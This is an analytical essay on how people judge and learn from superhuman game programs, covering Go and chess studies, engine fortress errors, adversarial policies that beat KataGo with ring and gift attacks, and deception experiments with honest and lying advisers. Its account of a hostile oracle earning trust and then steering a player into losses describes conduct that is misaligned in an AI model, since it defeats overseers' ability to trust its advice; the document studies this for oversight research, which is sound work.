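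An explanation that is too hard to use has limited practical value. Speelman warns that a player who prepares a complicated position with an engine may face a reply he did not analyse. The engine's evaluation may be correct, but the player now has to prove that the reply loses without the engine's help. Top players try to put their opponents in this situation. They look for moves well down the engine's list that the opponent probably has not studied, even if the engine can equalise against those moves.

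Professionals therefore sometimes reject an engine's move for reasons unrelated to the engine's evaluation of the position. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the grandmaster experiment, one player criticised a move that secured AlphaZero a draw as the wrong choice in practice. That may be good advice against a human opponent, but it is not evidence that AlphaZero had misjudged the position. Anyone counting disagreements between experts and a program would have to check whether each expert was judging the move's objective strength or its practical value against a human.

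### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

Lee said after the match that AlphaGo's play made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured whether professionals then changed how they played. The study analysed more than 5.8 million moves, taken from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. The players chose these moves themselves, so the study measures what they had learned, not how well they used a program during play.

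To score a human's move, KataGo, a superhuman Go program, estimated the chance of winning after that move and after its own choice in the same position. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move had a 54 per cent chance of winning and the human's had 51 per cent, the human's move scored 97.

Average move quality changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues allowed for differences between individual players, so the rise does not simply come from stronger players replacing weaker ones. They also found that professionals began to leave known sequences earlier. They called a move novel if it was the first in its game to produce a sequence that had never appeared in their database.

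The table gives their estimates in percentage points of winning chance, compared with other moves before AlphaGo.

| | Other moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After superhuman programs | +0.60 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Before 2016, novel moves, which leave known sequences, had been noticeably worse than other moves, but afterwards they were only slightly worse.

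On these numbers, novelty had a small direct role in the improvement, although the paper's title presents it as the cause. Each game has only one novel move by this definition. If a game supplies 60 moves to the analysis, novel moves account for about 3 per cent of the total gain. An early novel move might lead to better moves later in the game, but the regression does not test that. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

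### Copying moves or learning from them

Players might have improved simply by memorising what programs play. Shin and colleagues made three checks on the quality of moves:

- They removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved after 2016.
- They looked at later moves separately. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences, so a player could hardly have memorised the position. Quality still rose, at least up to move 50.
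- They looked at replies made just after an opponent had first departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would have run out. These improved as well.

Novel moves came earlier even when they differed from KataGo's choice. The result hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a sequence first played by a program would no longer count as new.

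These checks make it very unlikely that players were only reciting sequences. They are less good at ruling out cheaper kinds of imitation. A professional might learn that programs like a certain local pattern, play it in many different positions, and have no idea why it works. A move copied from another program, or from the second line on the display, would also differ from KataGo's first choice and could still be very good. KataGo gives credit for good moves whatever the player's reason for making them. (It also misjudges some unusual positions, which people later learned to exploit, but those are unlikely to matter much in a sample of this size.)

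An earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), comes closer to separating copying from learning. It compared the gap in quality between professionals' moves and a program's across periods when players had different access to AI. AlphaGo's games were public from 2016, so anyone could copy its moves. But players clearly improved only after they could also observe what the paper calls the programs' "reasoning processes", which in practice means the evaluations and expected continuations that analysis software displays. Such software lets players explore what happens after the move they would have made, which a published game doesn't show.

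However, the comparison relies on timing. By the time the software arrived, professionals had also had more time to learn from AlphaGo's games, and owning a program gave them far more positions to study. The historical data don't separate players who saw only a program's moves from players who also saw its evaluations and continuations. An experiment could assign players to these two groups and then test both on new positions.

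Even the well-established improvement is in how players choose their own moves. Better players are probably better judges, because they can refute more bad moves unaided. But the programs also kept improving. To learn whether professionals became better at catching a program's errors, someone would have to show them good and bad moves and ask which were which.

### How Schut and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero

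Go professionals chose what to study. In chess, Schut and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero for ideas that people did not seem to know, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search that explores possible continuations and chooses the one it rates best. For any position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a set of weights for which the weighted sum of the activations is high when the concept is present.

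To find one, they compared the line that AlphaZero preferred with a worse line from the same search. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse line, they looked for weights v that made

‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

The first part adds up the sizes of the weights, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. The second part requires the concept to be at least as strong throughout the line AlphaZero preferred as in the worse one. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality goes the other way. The researchers also added worse lines that branched off later, which made it less likely that the weights fitted only by accident.

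The researchers concentrated on positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. An idea that explained the difference had probably arisen late in training, so it was less likely to be elementary. They also chose layers of the network in which positions from AlphaZero's games seemed to vary in more ways than positions from human games. In layer 19, for example, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along 8,269 independent directions and positions from grandmaster games along 7,857. The difference is about 5 per cent, and the number of directions is only a rough stand-in for the number of concepts.

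The researchers discarded 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts because they were not useful for teaching. To test each concept, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating that concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same early version on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less.

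The researchers then applied a second filter, for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each concept from the main directions in AlphaZero's games and then from those in human games, and kept it only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates.

"Novel" here means that a concept is easier to express using patterns from AlphaZero's games than patterns from human games. A grandmaster may still have thought of it before. Schut and colleagues say that many of the ideas combine familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. In one position, most players would continue a direct attack on the black king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 and regrouped its pieces on the other side of the board, the only plan that kept White's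 advantage.

### What the grandmasters learned

The 2023 preprint names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, who has since become world champion. The results are anonymous, so the scores below cannot be matched to the names.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four positions per concept in each test. In the first phase, they chose a move and explained their thinking. In the second, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and its calculated continuations. Nobody told them what the concept was or which positions belonged together. In the third, they faced new positions illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

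| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 or 16 | +9 or +6 |

Schut and colleagues report a score of 7 out of 15 for the fourth grandmaster, but they also report a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16. The preprint's percentages, 38 and 44, also fit a score out of 16. Either way, the four grandmasters' total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24.

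Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 correct answers per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but it is unclear how they calculated it. Any 13 whole-number changes that fit this breakdown and add up to 11 have an ordinary standard error of at least 0.32, so the gain is at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. If we ignore the size of the changes, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen by chance about 11 per cent of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

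The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is also unclear, since the study had no control group. The researchers divided the positions between the two tests at random, but with four positions per concept, one set could easily have been harder by chance. They also acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. They think players of this strength already look for such moves, which is plausible but untested.

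The experiment with the early version of AlphaZero included a control that the grandmaster study lacked. Training the early version on random positions showed how much it gained from any good examples. Similarly, half of the grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before the final test. If they had improved as much as the others, the specific concepts would have added nothing. Each grandmaster also saw different concepts, so the table can't show who learned best or whether some concepts were easier.

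According to the preprint, grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. This suggests that they had thought of the right move but judged it inferior. An overseer who rejects good work makes the same kind of mistake.

After seeing the solutions, they called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and one described a position as "very complicated". But they knew the moves came from AlphaZero, so we can't tell from these comments, just as we can't from the later praise for move 37, what they would have said about the same moves from an unknown source.

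It is also hard to say what the grandmasters had learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop move to g5 as using tactical threats for long-term and defensive purposes, often by improving the placement of the pieces, but they warn that this description may be incomplete. They also found links between it and the known concepts of space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied it got none of four answers correct beforehand and two of four afterward. The player may have learned something useful that neither the player nor the researchers could put into words, although two extra correct answers could also be luck.

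During the lesson, the grandmasters could read AlphaZero's continuations but could not play their own move and see how AlphaZero would reply, a step that professionals rely on. Schut and colleagues suggest adding this step in future work, so that players can find out why AlphaZero did not choose their solution. They also suggest giving players more time.

### A test of judgment

Every solution the grandmasters saw in the second phase was AlphaZero's real choice, so they never had to decide whether to trust it. A player who learned to expect odd queen retreats would score better in the final phase, but might also approve one that was a blunder.

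The materials for a direct test already exist. The method for finding concepts produces a preferred line and at least one worse line from the same position. A researcher could show a grandmaster both, without evaluations or labels, and ask which was better and why. Someone who guessed would get 26 out of 52 right on average, and would get 33 or more right less than 4 per cent of the time. Repeating the test while letting the grandmaster consult an engine would measure assisted judgment. The engine would have to be weaker than AlphaZero, since a player with an equally strong one could copy its answer.

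## Positions that superhuman engines get wrong

The test suggested for the grandmasters would count AlphaZero's choice as the right answer. But a human reviewer can contribute most when the machine is wrong, and in both chess and Go there are positions where an ordinary player can see that a superhuman program has made a mistake. Chess players found many of these positions by looking for ideas that people understand and engines handle badly. In Go, people needed a computer search to find them.

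### A fortress that a beginner can check

In a fortress, one side has more material but can never break through. An engine may still report a winning advantage. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, give an example with nine pieces. (The letter of a square is its column, starting from White's left, and the number is its row, starting from White's side.)

- White has a king on b5, a bishop on f7, and pawns on e4, f5 and g6.
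- Black has a king on f8, and pawns on e5, f6 and g7.

White is ahead by a bishop, which is worth three points. But each white pawn has a black pawn directly in front of it. Pawns move straight ahead and capture diagonally, so none of the six can move.

White has to win a black pawn to make progress. All three stand on dark squares, which White's light-squared bishop can't reach, so the white king would have to capture one alone. It can't take the pawn on e5, which the pawn on f6 guards, or the pawn on f6, which the pawn on g7 guards. The black king guards the pawn on g7. White's king can't approach that pawn from the right-hand side of the board because black pawns cover g5 and h6, and the black king blocks the way on the other side.

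Black therefore moves the king back and forth between f8 and e7, or between g8 and h8 if White's king comes close. The bishop can never check a king on a dark square, so White cannot force checkmate. If Black runs out of legal moves without being in check, the game is a draw by stalemate.

Zahavy and colleagues also include a version in which White has nine light-squared bishops, or 27 points of extra material. This position is still a draw for the same reasons.

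The horizon effect can make an engine misjudge this position. In almost all the lines the engine searches, White is still a bishop ahead when the search stops. Extra bishops make this worse because they add to White's apparent advantage and multiply the number of lines. Edwards thought the same effect misled his engines when they compared two endings.

The amount of extra material can determine whether an engine evaluates a position correctly. In a position proposed by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three dark-squared bishops against four pawns, but cannot win if White keeps the king on light squares. When Zahavy and colleagues left Black only one of the bishops, a web version of Stockfish, not running at full strength, evaluated the position as a draw. With two bishops, it evaluated the position as winning for Black, although the second bishop is also confined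 to dark squares.

### How engines do on these puzzles

In 2021 the grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson tested several versions of Leela on a collection of fortresses, and also added or removed pieces to see whether the engine's answers changed. According to Zahavy and colleagues, even the best version failed on some positions after a million simulations, the search steps that extend and evaluate a line. In many of these positions, the search had explored the correct move too little. Results improved when Steingrimsson considered several of Leela's preferred moves rather than just the first and guided it through the stages of the position, much as correspondence players do.

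In other positions Leela chose the correct move but misjudged who stood better. This error may not hurt a player who is already defending a fortress, but it does more harm earlier in the game, when the stronger side is deciding whether to exchange into an ending that looks winning but isn't.

Steingrimsson suggested that a group of engines with different skills might solve more fortresses. Zahavy and colleagues tried this by training one network to play as ten different players. Nine of them earned an extra reward for placing their pieces differently from the others. Each player searched the position separately, and a rule then picked one player based on how highly each rated its best move.

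Two of the test sets contain positions collected or composed to be hard for computers. The Penrose set has 53 positions, many of them fortresses, and the engine has to classify each as a win, a draw or a loss. The Challenge set has 15 positions in which the engine has to find the right moves. The conventional engines had 20 minutes per move, and the AlphaZero programs had 100 million simulations.

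| Program | Penrose set | Challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 32% | 47% |
| Stockfish 15 | 57% | 51% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58% | 53% |
| AlphaZero | 45% | 30% |
| AlphaZero team, player chosen by rule | 50% | 42% |
| AlphaZero team, at least one player right | 55% | 53% |

The team did better than ordinary AlphaZero, but so did its one player trained without the extra reward, which scored 50 and 42 per cent alone. At this search length, the rule for choosing between players therefore added nothing on these two sets, though it helped on a larger set of hard puzzles. The last row shows that at least one player often found a correct answer that the rule failed to pick. Shoresh and Loewenstein's managers faced the same difficulty in finding the few decisions where the weaker player's move mattered.

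Crystal is a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses. With two minutes per move, it solved 54 per cent of the Penrose positions to Stockfish 15's 42 per cent, but with 20 minutes it solved only one more position than Stockfish 15.

At least 41 of the 53 Penrose positions are draws. A program that always answered "draw" would have scored at least 77 per cent, well ahead of every engine in the table. The comparison shows how strongly the engines favoured the side with more material. Zahavy and colleagues say people can solve most such puzzles, but they did not test any people.

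Engines can learn these positions if their training includes them. A smaller AlphaZero solved about 4 per cent of the Penrose set after normal training. When the researchers let it start half of its practice games from the puzzles, without giving it the solutions, it solved 96 per cent. They then trained it on some of the puzzles and tested it on 17 others. It solved 15 when the split was random, but only two when the 17 were all variations of one Penrose position that had not appeared in training, even though 15 of those 17 were draws. So it had learned the kinds of position it practised on without learning to recognise fortresses in general.

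Stockfish has since reached version 19, but nobody seems to have published a comparable score for that version. Newer neural networks give some reason to expect improvement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network that finds the only drawing move in one fortress and correctly evaluates the position as a draw, though one position is very little evidence. A similar type of network made Leela more than 100 Elo points stronger, according to *Chessformer*, but an engine can gain rating points without getting better at positions that rarely arise.

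That also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. A contributor to the forum discussion *Generalisation isn't actually that important* says fortress detection in Stockfish "hasn't been worth the additional complexity". He thinks somebody could easily make a version that handled fortresses but was slightly weaker overall.

Comparing engines can reveal some errors, because engines do not all fail on the same positions. In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave Stockfish and Leela a famous composed endgame called Plaskett's Puzzle, and Stockfish did better. But when two engines disagree, a person still has to work out which one is right.

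### The ring that KataGo could not see

The most serious known error of a superhuman game program is in Go. Players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, an "adversary", solely to beat the Go program KataGo.

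The adversary started with a random network and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo. The researchers gradually replaced these with stronger versions and let them search for longer. To plan a move, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict the reply. It could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights.

Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. They then trained a second adversary, which won by capturing stones. The table shows its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the restriction on passing. A visit is one step of KataGo's search before a move, so more visits mean a longer search.

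| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. Longer searches reduced their adversary's success, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo used ten million visits per move and it used only 600. A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

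The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo by drawing it into one particular mistake. KataGo ends up with a large ring of its own stones around a smaller group of the adversary's, and the adversary then fills the empty points next to the ring until it can capture the whole ring at once. A person can see the danger by counting the empty points the ring has left. For most of the game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent, and its estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

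Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that other people ran on a public Go server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each searched with 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against several Go programs.

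Pelrine's wins are better evidence of human understanding than a grandmaster's praise for a move already known to be AlphaZero's. He understood the weakness well enough to exploit it himself, against programs that the adversarial program had never trained on.

### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions containing these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the retrained program, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

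*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the old design was causing the error. Each row of the table shows how often an adversary trained against the repaired program beat it with a ring.

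| Repair | Program's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor, but an adversary still beat it by making a larger, longer ring. Tseng and colleagues also beat the December 2023 network with an unrelated method they call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the opponent take two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits but worked less well against longer searches.

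The repairs made attacks harder. After the nine rounds of training, one newly trained adversary won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training the adversary in the table took 26 per cent as much computing power as training the defended program. Still, people see the different rings as minor variations, all about equally easy to defend against, whereas KataGo had to learn each one more or less separately. The smaller AlphaZero had the same trouble with unfamiliar fortresses.

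Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that trains only against copies of itself rarely reaches positions that its own play avoids, so errors in how it evaluates them can persist through any amount of training. They did not test this explanation. Their results for the May 2024 network seem to be the latest published for a repaired KataGo, so it is uncertain how vulnerable the program is now.

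### Finding an error and confirming it

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to analyse games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited the ring error before their adversary found it. Professionals learned a great deal from Go programs in those years, as their improved moves show, but they did not learn where the programs were wrong.

Go players had the skill to spot the error, since counting the empty points next to a group is one of the first things they learn. But nobody had shown them the right positions, probably because sensible opponents don't play the way the adversary does. The adversary could play a very large number of games with no regard for good style and keep whatever worked. This took 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, as well as unlimited access to a copy of the network.

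Fortresses show that people can also find engine errors themselves if they have a good idea of what to look for. Chess players already knew about fortresses before they began composing them to confuse engines, but Go players had no similar idea that would have led them to test KataGo on rings of stones.

Some automated searches do not need an opponent. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes having a chess engine evaluate pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image with the colours swapped. If the evaluations differ, at least one of them is wrong, and an amateur can confirm that the positions are equivalent without knowing who is winning. The method would miss a fortress that the engine misjudged the same way in both versions.

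All these errors are rare in ordinary play. Stockfish 15 solved more than 99 per cent of a set of difficult puzzles from Lichess games, although that figure overstates its accuracy because Stockfish had also checked the solutions. Overriding the engine whenever a position looks locked helps only if the engine is wrong in such positions more often than the break-even rate, and in ordinary games it probably isn't. But an opponent can make the errors common by steering games towards them. KataGo's error hardly affected its strength against normal players, but at 4,096 visits it lost almost every game to an adversary that played to reach the error.

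The errors were easy to confirm, largely because people could play the games out. When KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent and then loses the ring and the game, people can see the mistake without relying on an expert. Playing out a fortress is less conclusive. If an engine plays both sides and White never breaks through, White may have missed a winning plan. A tablebase would give a definite answer, but the example above has two more pieces than tablebases cover. The argument about light and dark squares is stronger evidence than any number of drawn games because it rules out every winning plan.

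The argument that a locked position must be a draw can also mislead. In one variation of Penrose's position, White can advance a pawn and force checkmate in five moves. The position looks as locked as the other variations, and someone who had learned from them might call it a draw. Stockfish's web version evaluated it as winning for Black.

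## Trials with advisers who may lie

Engines misjudge fortresses and rings, but they don't try to mislead anyone. People who oversee a more capable AI system may not be able to assume the same of it. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposed using chess to study what a player should do with advice from a much stronger adviser who may want the player to lose. In 2023, amateurs tried versions of this idea with human advisers. Controlled experiments on chess advice have also been run, but with advisers who were trying to help.

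### The chess oracle proposal

In the proposed game, the player faces an opponent of about equal strength. Before every move, the player gets a message from an oracle, a program that can advise but not act. At the start, the oracle is randomly assigned the goal of making the player win or making the player lose. The player knows the odds of each goal but not which one was assigned.

Miller and colleagues suggested using machine learning to train the player, the opponent and both kinds of oracle, and later replacing the player with humans. The opponent would train separately, as if oracles did not exist. The main result would be a threshold: the probability of a friendly oracle below which the player does best to ignore all advice. A threshold of 40 per cent would be less encouraging for oversight than one of 20 per cent. To check that the player was using the advice, the experimenters could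 make the player choose a move first, and then allow only that move or one that the oracle proposed.

If following a friendly suggestion helps the player as much as following a hostile one hurts, the threshold has the same form as the break-even rate for overrides. For a player who follows a share a of friendly suggestions and a share b of hostile ones, it is

p = b / (a + b).

A player who follows everything has a threshold of 50 per cent. To lower it to 20 per cent, the player must follow friendly suggestions four times as often as hostile ones. The threshold therefore measures how well the player tells good advice from bad when a hostile adviser is trying to make the bad advice look good.

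A player in a nearly hopeless position has little to lose, so they should follow even an oracle that is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues would therefore track the player's estimated chance of winning, or use a version of Go in which the player tries to maximise the final score and can always lose more points.

A hostile oracle cannot suggest obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. It also has to decide when to suggest them. Good advice earns trust, but too much of it may give the player a position that is easy to win without help.

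A friendly oracle may do better by recommending a weaker move that the player can recognise as good, because the best move may look strange and a hostile oracle can copy anything a friendly one says. Suppose the best move would add 20 percentage points to the player's chance of winning, but the player would accept it only 30 per cent of the time. Recommending it would add 6 points on average. Recommending a plainer move that adds 10 points, and that the player accepts 80 per cent of the time, would add 8.

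A player who trusts the oracle completely may still do better with a simpler move, because of the "curse of knowledge" that held back Shoresh and Loewenstein's expert manager. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues propose choosing recommendations based on how well the person is likely to do afterwards.

Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when an oracle can prove that it is friendly. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. A friendly oracle suggests the great prize first. A hostile one would never do so, because the trust it gained would only let it steer the player away from the small prize, which is worth less. After finding the great prize, the player can safely follow the second suggestion.

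A second version of the game adds a trap that does enormous harm, but only if the player opens it second. A hostile oracle would give away the great prize to earn enough trust for the trap, so good advice in the first round no longer proves anything about its intentions. Chess seems closer to this version, since a player who has had 30 good moves from an adviser can still lose by following a bad one.

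### Two games of Deception Chess

Nobody seems to have published results with oracles trained in this way. In October 2023, a member of the forum LessWrong who writes as Zane proposed a trial with human advisers, one honest and two deceptive. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser and the deceivers were Adam Yedidia and a forum member called Aphyer.

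The player, Alex, played at very roughly 800 to 900 on the US Chess scale, and the advisers at about 1500 to 1600. Their opponent was Komodo 12, a deliberately weak program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. On those estimates, the Elo formula gives Alex an expected score of 5 to 15 per cent without help. The players discussed each move in a group chat and used about two and a half of the three hours allowed for the game.

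Alex reached an easily won position, and the deceivers resigned. By then Yedidia had admitted to lying, so Alex only had to decide whether Zane or Aphyer was the honest adviser. He gave a 70 per cent chance that it was Aphyer, who was in fact a deceiver.

Three moments in the game help to explain how he could play well and still trust the wrong person:

- At move 17, Yedidia suggested a pawn advance. Zane overlooked Black's reply and raised little objection, and the advance was Alex's first big mistake.
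- At move 21, Aphyer warned that moving the queen to d5, which Zane supported, would get it trapped and was probably a plot. Aphyer had made up the danger and thought he was talking Alex out of the best move. An engine later showed that the danger was real, and that the quieter queen move Alex chose was best.
- At move 30, Zane recommended a pawn sacrifice that led to a simple win. It made everyone suspicious, and Alex chose something else.

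Afterwards Zane wondered whether he should have kept quiet about the sacrifice, even though he believed in it. This is the problem a friendly oracle faces. A reader suggested that an adviser could name the move he thinks best, admit that it looks suspicious, and recommend a safer one.

Aphyer had planned to build Alex's trust with almost entirely honest advice and betray it later. But Komodo played much worse than he expected, and the game ended before he could do real damage. He thought another 15 moves would probably have been enough. His plan failed for the reason Miller and colleagues had described, that too much good advice can win the game.

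In the second game, Max Thibodeaux, who was new to chess, played Black against Komodo 10, which Chess.com rated at 1400. Zane considered that rating inflated. The advisers all had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. Conor Bekaert was honest, and Blake Young and Henri Lemoine were deceptive. The time limit was again three hours in total.

Thibodeaux did not know chess notation well, and at move 15 he mistakenly played a different pawn move from the one his advisers suggested. He was still doing well until move 22, when White's queen was attacking his queen. Young advised him to ignore this and take a rook with his knight. Bekaert insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Thibodeaux was worried about the clock and took the rook immediately, though the whole game used only a little over two of the three hours. White took his queen and gave checkmate 11 moves later. If Thibodeaux had exchanged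 queens first, his knight could have taken the rook on the next move.

Thibodeaux said afterwards that he had been sure Young was lying, though he may have become sure only after losing the queen. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but once Zane told him, he correctly named Lemoine as the other with 90 per cent confidence. Recognising a dishonest adviser and rejecting bad advice are evidently different tasks, since Alex chose good moves but trusted the wrong adviser, while Thibodeaux identified both liars but lost by following one of them.

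Two games with confused notation and clock pressure prove very little, especially without comparison games in which the same players had no advisers or three honest ones. A beginner who misreads notation might lose however good the advice is. Some readers objected that confusion and lack of time belong in the experiment, because people who get help from AI will have the same troubles and honest advisers should anticipate them. That is a good reason to include them, but games with honest advisers would still be needed to tell how much of the damage came from the lies, and Zane organised no further games.

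### Willis's debates

Three weeks after the first game appeared, Richard Willis invited readers of *AI debate* (2023) to judge single positions instead of whole games. He wrote the arguments for two imaginary AIs that recommended different moves, one honestly and one deceptively. He aimed the exercise at players rated below about 1500 on the FIDE scale and asked them not to use an engine.

The debate about the first position was a fixed text, so readers could not ask questions. One AI recommended keeping the queens on the board, and the other recommended exchanging them. Keeping them was better, although the exchange was also good for Black. Three readers chose the exchange, including the two strongest players who answered, rated 2100 by US Chess and 1900 on Chess.com. The stronger of the two called one of the honest AI's arguments "total nonsense", but Willis himself believed that argument.

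The third, who guessed his Chess.com strength at about 1450, spent more than 20 minutes on the position and at first trusted the honest AI. He then tried to check its main line, which was too long for him to follow, and noticed that it had left out a strong move. That made him suspicious enough to switch to the deceptive AI, whose argument he was by then too tired to examine as closely.

Two other readers favoured the better move. One, rated about 1400 on Chess.com, distrusted the other AI because it had not covered all the opponent's replies. The second reasoned mainly about how the puzzle had been created. The exchange looked like the move a person would think of first, so he guessed that an engine had shown Willis something better. Someone judging a real AI system would not have that clue.

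In the second position, players could ask questions, and a wrong choice did much more damage. By the engine's evaluation, the honest AI's pawn move kept White two pawns ahead, while the deceptive AI's pawn move left White two pawns behind. A player who had also tried the fixed debate questioned both AIs at length. He pretended he was about to ignore them and choose his own move, to see how they would respond. He then chose the deceptive AI's move, 75 per cent confident that this AI was the honest one.

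His questions were sensible, but most were about a knight move that Black might play in reply. The deceptive AI's key lie was its claim, in its opening statement, that a certain pawn capture would lose material for Black. In fact the capture refuted White's move. The player accepted the claim because he could see White winning material, and he never asked the honest AI about it. With Stockfish's help he followed the line for six moves by each side and still couldn't see why Black was winning.

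Willis concluded that his first puzzle was a poor choice because the two moves were too close in strength and the lines too complicated. He also played the part of both AIs himself, so neither could be fooled by a bluff he had seen through. There were only a handful of volunteers, and one of the positions was missing a knight when he first posted it. The exercise still shows where a conscientious judge went wrong. Being able to ask questions did not help the judge much, because he did not know which claim to ask about.

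### Controlled studies of advice

Few chess studies address these questions. Of the 84 recent chess studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi classified, seven evaluated how well humans and AI complemented each other, and six evaluated whether explanations were correct or useful.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) tested explanations of chess moves on 108 people recruited online. The participants practised on up to ten easy puzzles about two basic tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (attacking a piece that shields a more valuable one). After a wrong move, a program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation, a second got empty ones such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got informative ones such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then had up to five new puzzles to solve without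 help.

The score rewarded speed as well as accuracy:

score = 1 / √(moves × seconds).

Each puzzle required two correct moves, so a person who made no mistakes scored 0.129 if they finished in 30 seconds and 0.102 if they finished in 48.

| Explanations | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

Informative explanations led to better test scores than empty ones (p = 0.024), but not to statistically significantly better scores than no explanation. The test results come from 208 attempts by 70 people, after Shymanski and colleagues removed about 44 per cent of attempts in each group as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes. If the analysis treated several attempts by the same person as independent, the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

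The groups did not differ detectably in their satisfaction or in how well they thought the program had explained its moves. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so nobody could compare different kinds. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of asking people whether an explanation helped them. The recommended moves were always correct, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped people reject bad advice.

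Poulidis, Ge and colleagues used chess to study two other kinds of help. An attention signal tells players that a position is critical without suggesting a move, while an action signal recommends one. Writing for INSEAD Knowledge, they warn that action signals are riskier when they rest on incomplete or noisy data. However, the recommendations in their chess study were highly accurate, so the study is also weak evidence about how players handle bad ones. Attention signals leave the choice of move to the player, but a hostile adviser could stay silent at the critical moment.

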